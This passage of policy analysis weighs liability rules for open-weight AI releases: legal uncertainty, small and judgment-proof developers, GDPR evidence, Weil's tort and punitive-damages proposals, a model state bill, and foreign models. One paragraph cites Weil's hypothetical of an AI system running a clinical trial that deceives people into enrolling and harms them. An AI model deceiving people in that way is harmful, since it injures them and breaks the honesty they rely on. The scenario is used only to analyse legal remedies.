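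But courts may clarify the law on open models unusually slowly. They can rule only on cases that people bring, and victims who cannot identify the model involved will bring few. If careful releasers stop publishing, courts will also see fewer cases about what careful release looks like. Defendants may also prefer to leave a question open. Tran describes how a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the host to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI could have argued that Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, also covered its chatbot. It won on ordinary defamation grounds instead, so the court never had to decide whether Section 230 applied.

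A developer that expects ten years of legal uncertainty has more reason to stop releasing models openly than one that expects two. It therefore makes sense to compare the uncertainty a proposed rule would add with the uncertainty that already exists, including how long each would last. SB 1047 might eventually have reduced the existing uncertainty. AI LEAD would probably add to it, unless its sponsors define "defective condition" before anyone has to sue.

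Raskolnikov's simulations suggest that as the law becomes clearer, people may take less care, but their actions are generally more likely to be legal. Clearer law also left them better off in nearly all the scenarios he considered plausible. These results suggest that regulators who prefer vague law because they think it frightens people into staying well within the limits are often mistaken. Supporters of liability can therefore ask for precise definitions without giving up much deterrence, as long as the definitions do not also excuse careless releases.

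## Whether liability favours the largest companies

The claim that liability favours the largest companies rests mainly on the cost of legal advice, which a startup has to pay from a far smaller budget than Google does. Clearer law would reduce that cost but not eliminate it. However, injured people would rather sue a company that can pay them, and a developer with few assets has little to lose in court.

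### The same legal bill on two budgets

Much of the cost of liability is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the developer's business. A lawyer who reviews a release reads the same licence, test results and court rulings whether a hundred people or a million will download the model. An insurer has to investigate even a small developer before quoting a price. A defendant has to pay experts to explain the model to a court, even if few people use it.

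Suppose, with invented figures, that a startup has an annual budget of $2 million and a large company spends $20 billion a year on AI.

| Cost | Share of the startup's budget | Share of the large company's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of one release, $60,000 | 3% | 0.0003% |
| Defence of one suit, $1 million | 50% | 0.005% |

Each bill takes up 10,000 times as much of the startup's budget as of the large company's. But the large company would face more bills, because it releases more models and attracts more suits. If its lawyers review 200 releases and defend 50 suits in a year, it spends $62 million, or 0.31% of its budget. A startup with one release and a 2% chance of a suit should expect to spend $80,000, or 4% of its budget. The startup is still at a disadvantage, but its share is about 13 times the large company's rather than 10,000 times.

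Damages are different because they depend on the harm. A model with a thousand times as many users will probably cause many more accidents, so its developer will owe more. Damages are hard on the startup because they arrive all at once. One $10 million award equals five years of its budget, while the large company can treat such awards as a regular expense.

### Developers who cannot pay

Nobody can collect more from a defendant than the defendant owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as costing only $30,000, and so has too little reason to avoid it.

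The same reasoning applies to four invented releasers, each with a 0.5% chance of owing $10 million under strict liability.

| Releaser | Assets | Most it could pay | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $2,000 | $2,000 | $10 |
| Startup | $1 million | $1 million | $5,000 |
| University | $500 million | $10 million | $50,000 |
| Large company | $100 billion | $10 million | $50,000 |

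The university has the best reason to complain, because it faces the same expected damages as the large company but has no customers to charge. The hobbyist's actual expected damages are probably below $10, since few lawyers would sue for $2,000.

When one party does not pay, lawyers look for a richer defendant. Cessna paid in *Bybee* after the pilot failed to, and patients sued DuPont when Vitek went bankrupt. A large company that publishes weights could similarly have to defend suits over models that insolvent startups had adapted. This risk is a disadvantage of being large, though a company can largely avoid it by keeping its weights private.

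Having few assets also makes developers less careful. The $30,000 of testing, for example, cuts the chance of a $10 million injury from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it would reduce the expected damages of a startup with $4 million only from $40,000 to $20,000, so a startup that cared only about money would skip the tests. Under negligence, the startup would run them, because testing would remove the whole $40,000 in expected damages. Shavell found in general that the problem is milder under negligence, but it does not disappear. Here, a startup with less than $3 million would skip the tests under either rule.

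Small developers may keep releasing models under a liability law, but partly because their victims would bear any losses the developers couldn't pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in AI legal services, where a company with few assets can serve thousands of users cheaply but could never compensate them all for a systematic error. A hobbyist who uploads a popular model is in a similar position.

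Some small developers will be more careful than this arithmetic suggests. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, showed that risk-averse people with few assets may take more care than richer people do. A founder with everything invested in one startup might well behave this way.

On Shavell's argument, small releasers also have a reason to decline insurance even when they can get it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but that would bring back the chilling-effect objection. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such rules may keep people with few assets out of activities they should be free to pursue.

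Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests requiring only a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal would spare small releasers the premiums, but people harmed by their models would be no better off than they are now.

### Exempt startups and their suppliers

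Legislators can also exempt small developers outright, as SB 1047's thresholds would have done, but those developers may still lose the large models they build on. If Meta stopped publishing weights, an exempt startup would have to use an older model, download a foreign one or pay for access to a closed one.

Liability would probably benefit companies that sell access to closed models and might hurt Meta, so it could help some very large companies at the expense of others. Even the closed companies might not profit much. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that restrictions on open models could raise the price of AI and slow its adoption, which would reduce the leading laboratories' margins. Liability that drove open models off the market might have the same effect.

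### Android apps after the EU's privacy law

The most comparable large study of small developers under a costly new law concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%.

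The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so their loss mattered less than it might seem. Joel Waldfogel, an economist who co-wrote the study, said on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022) that the missing launches were the real harm. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law prevented successes along with failures. If people are equally bad at predicting which open models will prove useful, losing many obscure releases could do more harm than one would expect from their download counts.

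Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps because the legal situation was uncertain. Nobody seems to have asked people who release open models the same questions on this scale.

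The study has no proper control group. Among apps whose developers' locations were known, 42% of apps from the EU left within a year, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues reply that the GDPR also covers foreign developers with European users. But Google was removing outdated apps from its store at about the same time, and the total number of apps in Apple's store fell much less. Waldfogel accepts that Google's clean-up caused some of the earlier exits. The fall in launches is better evidence, since launches in Apple's store also dropped by about half.

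Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, its compliance costs are an imperfect guide to the effects of liability. App developers had to pay for legal advice and data protection before anyone complained, even if they had no savings. The law also reduced their income. Of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. Under a liability rule, a developer pays for little beyond precautions, advice and insurance if nobody is hurt, and a poor developer has less to lose than a rich one. The app study is therefore useful evidence about the cost of legal review, but it probably overstates how many hobbyists the threat of damages would deter.

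### Did large companies gain market share?

The app study counted products and did not measure whether large companies took over the market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) address that question more directly in *Privacy & market concentration*, which covers more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, audience measurement and other services.

One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration, the extent to which a few companies dominate, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook drove the increase. By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising was still about 6% more concentrated.

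Websites may have kept the largest suppliers because they trusted them to comply with the law or thought their products were better, rather than because of fixed costs. Liability could affect open models in the same way if businesses chose suppliers rich enough to share the cost of a lawsuit, as the AI LEAD Act would encourage clinics to do.

Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The French authority then fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million, and the following year it fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000. Google had gained relative market share at first, but it also received the largest of these fines.

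There seems to be no comparable study of market shares after a change in liability law, and the earlier cases support different conclusions. Lawsuits helped make Lederle the only national seller of DTP vaccine for a time, but the companies that withdrew were not small. In light aircraft, the leading manufacturers bore the heaviest costs and lost market share to kit planes.

### What companies have asked for

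Most of the largest companies that have taken a public position on liability have not welcomed it, as one might expect them to if it handed them the market. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, criticised SB 1047, as did Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, so large and small organisations were on the same side. OpenAI later supported the Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from some suits. Anthropic, which like OpenAI sells access to closed models, opposed that shield.

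Nvidia's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, shows how widely companies support open models, but it is poor evidence of their views on liability. The first version had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. The signatories opposed "premature restrictions on open models" while American officials were considering limits on Chinese ones. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights after release but did not discuss who should pay for any resulting harm, so a company could sign the letter and still support strict liability.

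Google and OpenAI were not among the letter's first signatories. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, they joined within days, after their absence had become the main story. They may have agreed with the letter all along or wanted to avoid bad publicity.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Critics accused the company of wanting to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, but doubted that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and spoke favourably of proposals that would exempt startups and academics. This position also concerns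 regulation, and it is consistent with both sincere worry about safety and a commercial interest in fewer open competitors.

Lobbying is weak evidence of who would gain even when companies do address liability, because a company can gain market share from a law and still lose money. Suppose a liability law costs a large company $100 million a year and drives out small competitors, whose customers bring it another $40 million. The company gains market share but earns $60 million less, so it has good reason to oppose the law. A company that keeps its models closed might support the same law because its expected liability is small, or because it believes the law would prevent accidents.

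Small releasers' interests are even harder to infer from lobbying, because following a bill and proposing amendments take about as much work for a small releaser as for a large one. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded California to exempt freely modifiable operating systems from its age-attestation law, but adds that such successes take scarce technical and legal expertise. A hobbyist who has taken no position on a liability bill may never have heard of it.

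## The reply that liability should stop some releases

Many supporters of liability agree that it would stop some releases, and they want it to. A releaser gets the citations, influence or sales that come from publishing a model, while strangers suffer most of the harm. If the releaser does not have to pay for that harm, it will publish some models that do more harm than good.

Suppose a company has trained three models, each worth $20 million to the company and $300 million to society, including the company.

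| | Expected harm to strangers | Company's choice without liability | Company's choice if it pays for all harm | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $1 billion | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
| Model B | $100 million | Publish | Withhold | Publish |
| Model C | $10 million | Publish | Publish | Publish |

Without liability, the company publishes Model A and leaves society $700 million worse off. Strict liability prevents this release, though someone who only counts releases would see that as a loss. Strict liability also stops Model B, the kind of release that opponents of liability want to protect.

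### Weil's case for tort law

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares liability with a pollution tax. A government can tax carbon because each ton does about the same damage whoever emits it. Nobody can set a similar tax on a developer's decisions in advance, but Weil expects that courts will usually be able to trace harm to a particular AI system and the people behind it. Courts are less likely to manage this with open models, since victims may never learn which model an attacker used.

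Weil prefers strict liability to negligence partly because courts would not have to decide what a careful developer would have done in a highly technical field. He also argues that negligence requires only well-established precautions, so a developer that has taken them gains little by looking for better ones. Under strict liability, an open releaser would benefit from inventing safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

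Both rules work badly for the largest disasters, because even a rich company is judgment-proof against them. Suppose the $1 billion of expected harm from Model A is a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A company worth $10 billion faces expected damages of only $10 million, so it publishes the model for the $20 million gain. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

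Weil's remedy is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is $2 billion in expected harm. Each victim would therefore also receive $20 million in punitive damages. Weil would also have legislatures require insurance in proportion to a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model.

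Weil acknowledges that punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and that courts are reluctant to award many times the victim's losses. The scheme also fails if catastrophes happen without smaller accidents first. A company running its own model may notice a near miss, but near misses with openly released weights happen on other people's computers, where there may be nobody to report them.

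Weil also accepts that liability cannot reach every harm from open release. If terrorists attacked with a biological weapon they had built using a modified Llama 4, Meta could plausibly be liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned from Llama 4, OpenAI rushed out a system to stay ahead of them, and that system hurt somebody, no court would make Meta pay. He therefore thinks some direct regulation of open release may be justified.

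### Free models and altered models

Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under traditional judge-made law, people who gave away tainted food were as liable as people who sold it. Legislatures later created limited safe harbours for donors. American federal law, for instance, protects people who donate food to charities in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent.

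In his later essay on AI, Choi accepts that open releasers are often generous and that society benefits greatly, but he still expects them to take due care. His argument supports holding releasers liable for negligence, but not making a careful university pay. A safe harbour modelled on the one for food would hold the university to a lower standard than ordinary negligence does.

A rule can also leave the original releaser free of liability by placing it on whoever changed the model last. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) considered a terrorist who caused a pandemic with help from a model whose safeguards somebody had removed. They expected that, under the AI Act then being negotiated, the unknown person who had altered and published the model would be liable. Victims might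 never find that person, who could not pay for the damage from a pandemic anyway. The original developer would owe nothing and would have no financial reason to hold the weights back.

One proposal would make developers of frontier models liable for catastrophes that result from publishing the weights or failing to prevent their theft, no matter who causes the damage. Lawmakers would set a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, require evidence that the risk was known, and perhaps cap total liability. Developers who released weights would have to insure against such catastrophes or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge more for more dangerous models and nothing for a model that offered no feasible path to catastrophe.

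Requiring evidence that the risk was known gives developers a reason not to look for it, though insurers could insist on tests before quoting a price. The optional cap is harder to defend. Gopal and colleagues took it from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear operators. Weil rejects that law as a model for AI because the public bears any losses above the limit, which are the losses he most wants developers to prevent.

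American negligence law does not automatically excuse the original developer when someone else alters its model. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse they foreseeably enabled, though he leaves open how far their liability should go. The gap that worried Gopal and colleagues would appear if legislatures adopted the White House's March 2026 proposal to protect developers from liability for other people's unlawful use.

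### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* in July 2026 as a bill for state legislatures to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

A developer is covered if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and has a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill puts the compute threshold in brackets, which invites each state to choose its own. Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

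- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum cost

Deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months. If a popular model recommended fatal doses to 100 patients in 100 hospitals within a year, its developer would be liable, even though the harm would not have looked like one disaster.

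The bill exempts accredited universities and colleges, businesses that use or adapt a model, hosting companies, and ordinary users. These exemptions cover only liability under the bill, so a victim could still sue a careless university for negligence.

Under the bill, a developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the model or its derivatives within five years of release. This rule closes the gap that Gopal and colleagues identified. It may treat open releasers more leniently than closed developers, who are liable for all catastrophic harm with no such time limit. But the bill doesn't state that the rule for open weights replaces the general rule, so a victim harmed in the sixth year could try to rely on the general one. Victims also have six years to sue after discovering an injury, so a developer could face a suit 11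 years after release, or later if the injury took time to discover.

The five premises of the chilling-effect objection fare differently against this bill.

| Premise | Under the model bill |
|---|---|
| The rule raises releasers' exposure | True of frontier developers, and intended |
| Small releasers cannot bear the exposure | Mostly irrelevant, since few would have any |
| Small releasers stop releasing models | Unlikely, though they may lose large models to build on |
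| Large companies gain | Doubtful, since large closed developers are liable too |
| Society loses more than it gains | Unresolved |

The university group, the student with the medical model and the startup that spends $5 million on training would all owe nothing under the bill in 2026. The Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists startups among those the bill would not cover. But the bill has no exemption for startups or for nonprofits outside higher education, so it would cover any that exceeded the threshold with a dangerous enough model.

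The bill might also deter too little. It includes neither Weil's insurance requirement nor his punitive damages for near misses, so the company worth $10 billion would still profit from publishing Model A. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had also wanted courts to presume negligence when somewhat less advanced systems caused harm. The 2026 bill drops that presumption and leaves those systems to existing law.

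### Benefits that go to other people

Model B is the main problem for strict liability. Releasing it would leave society $200 million better off, but the company withholds it to avoid having to pay for $100 million of harm while keeping only $20 million of the benefit.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, and he doubts that any court would accept that.

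A rule limited to catastrophes would not apply to either example, because one theft or one wrong diagnosis falls far short of the Institute's definition of a catastrophe. The rule would still stop the release of Model B if the $100 million is the expected harm from a catastrophe.

Weil answers that governments should reward benefits to others directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than by letting developers escape the cost of harm. In the example, $280 million of each model's benefit goes to other people. If the government paid the company that sum for each release and also held it strictly liable, the company would publish Models B and C and withhold Model A, which is the best result for society. For this to work, the company would need enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm.

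Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could calculate such payments for a technology with so many uses. He also points out that a subsidised developer would still have reason to make its model refuse useful requests that carry some risk. The second objection matters less for open models, because users can remove the refusals and the developer's main choice is whether to publish at all. But the first objection is serious, because nobody has a reliable estimate of what most open models are worth to other people.

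It is easier to find political support for open models than a way to price them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on a bill to promote the use of American open-source models. Promotion alone would not solve the problem of Model B, because the payment would have to rise with each release's benefit to other people.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

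Another difficulty is that a developer's expected damages can exceed the marginal risk of its release, which Kapoor and colleagues use to mean the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose attackers already have several comparable models, and the chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 0.1%. A new release raises that chance to 0.11%, which adds $100 million of expected harm. If attackers would use the new model in half of all such disasters, its developer faces $550 million in expected damages under strict liability, more than five times the expected harm the release added.

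The developer could argue that its model did not cause the disaster because the attacker would otherwise have used another model to bring it about. A court might agree, but the Institute's bill has no equivalent of SB 1047's exclusion for information that people could easily find elsewhere.

Supporters of liability can reasonably answer that if ten companies publish similar models, each can say that the other nine were available anyway, and none of them pays for a risk they created together. The first developer to publish a model with a particular dangerous ability cannot use that excuse. A fair rule would probably compare a release with what was available on the day it came out, and would make the developer show that the alternatives were as useful to an attacker. A closed model with working safeguards and a record of its users would not count as such an alternative.

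Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability becomes less attractive as dangerous abilities spread. Once many attackers can find software flaws with AI, another open model may help defenders more than attackers. He regards this as an unsettled empirical question. A negligence rule would at least let a court consider the evidence on both sides.

### Cheaper training

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as training gets cheaper. SB 1047 also set a minimum training cost to prevent this, but the Institute's bill has none, so it could eventually cover the startup with $5 million.

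The bill's other condition, that the model be capable of causing a catastrophe, offers some protection. It would matter most if states lowered the compute threshold, because many models above the new threshold would be harmless. But it is hard to tell before release whether a model meets this condition, and a model that has already caused a catastrophe would almost automatically meet it.

Better training methods create the opposite problem, because a smaller model may become dangerous without passing the threshold. Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047. Legislatures can amend a threshold, but they may be slow to do it. The insurance scheme proposed by Gopal and colleagues would adjust automatically, since premiums would depend on what a model could do rather than how much computing went into it. However, small developers might have to pay for an assessment to show that their models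 were harmless.

### Safety research

Researchers who study how models work internally often need to inspect and alter the weights, which they generally cannot do through an API. Ramakrishnan counts this access among the main benefits of open release, because it lets academics and independent researchers examine models without working for the companies that built them. If liability ended the release of frontier weights, outsiders could still study older and smaller models but might miss dangers that appear only in the most capable ones.

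Developers could instead give vetted researchers the weights and everyone else an API. Intermediate arrangements like this one support Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's (2026) criticism of the assumption that a model must be either open or closed. Developers can also release a model in stages, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use it to find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers get it. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic has done this with a powerful model.

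Vetted access would preserve much of the research at lower risk, but the developer would choose the researchers. It might refuse someone who had embarrassed it, and a student with a good idea and no reputation would have little chance. Legislators could let an independent body decide who qualifies. They would also need to settle whether sharing weights under contract counts as releasing them, which the Institute's bill does not specify.

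### Foreign models

If American companies stopped publishing weights, American businesses could download Chinese models instead, and many already do. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published a report on a seven-month investigation. Its foreword attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

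IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months. Anysphere built its main coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a fact that became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

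The chairmen also describe a dangerous release that American liability would probably not have stopped. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was comparable to Mythos Preview at a serious kind of hacking task. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview, an American model, had been considered too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that somebody used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions.

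These facts weaken the case for a purely American rule. The Institute's bill would apply to foreign developers whose models people use in the state, but a judgment against Zhipu would be much harder to collect than to win. Weil concedes this and suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible.

However, they are poor evidence that liability causes businesses to choose Chinese models, because American companies turned to those models when no American law had clearly increased open releasers' liability. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Garbarino and Moolenaar want an American programme to build competitive open models, and restrictions on Chinese ones in federal contracts and critical infrastructure. Liability that stopped American releases would make the programme's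 goal harder to reach.

Foreign substitutes may also arrive late or become unavailable. If withholding an American model delays attackers by five months, defenders can use that time to fix flaws. The chairmen report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Beijing restricts access, startups that rely on Chinese weights could lose access to new ones.

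Legislators could reduce foreign releasers' advantage by making American businesses liable for harm caused by the foreign models they use. The AI LEAD Act would do this where the developer is beyond the court's reach. The Institute's bill exempts those businesses. Neither bill would help the victim of a criminal who downloads a Chinese model at home.

### Telling dangerous releases apart before harm occurs

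Both sides need a way to recognise Model A before anyone publishes it. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer and its insurer, while licensing gives it to officials. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Under negligence, the developer has to predict what a court will think after an accident. Weil notes that a jury will know more about a model's risks than a regulator did beforehand. But by then it is too late to prevent further copies of an open model.

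The problem is less severe for models that stay on a company's computers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide, which would have been impossible if their weights had been published.

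Ramakrishnan doubts that lawmakers can draw a clean line around dangerous abilities. A model that can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure is plainly dangerous, but finding flaws in complex software helps both attackers and defenders, and finding them in simple software is routine. He argues that any sensible line would depend on weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already involves.

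Developers might still be able to tell dangerous models from safe ones well enough by testing them before release. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible. Suppose developers plan to publish 1,000 models in a year, two of them as harmful as Model A, and a test detects 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average, the test stops 1.8 dangerous releases and about 50 safe ones. Preventing the dangerous releases saves society $1.26 billion, at $700 million each. If each safe model would have brought a net benefit of $10 million, stopping 50 costs $500 million, and the test is worth using. If each would have brought $50 million, the cost is $2.5 billion, and society would do better without the test.

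Testing only the 20 most capable models would stop about one safe release instead of 50. It would prevent just as much harm if both dangerous models were among the 20, but none if both were smaller, untested models.
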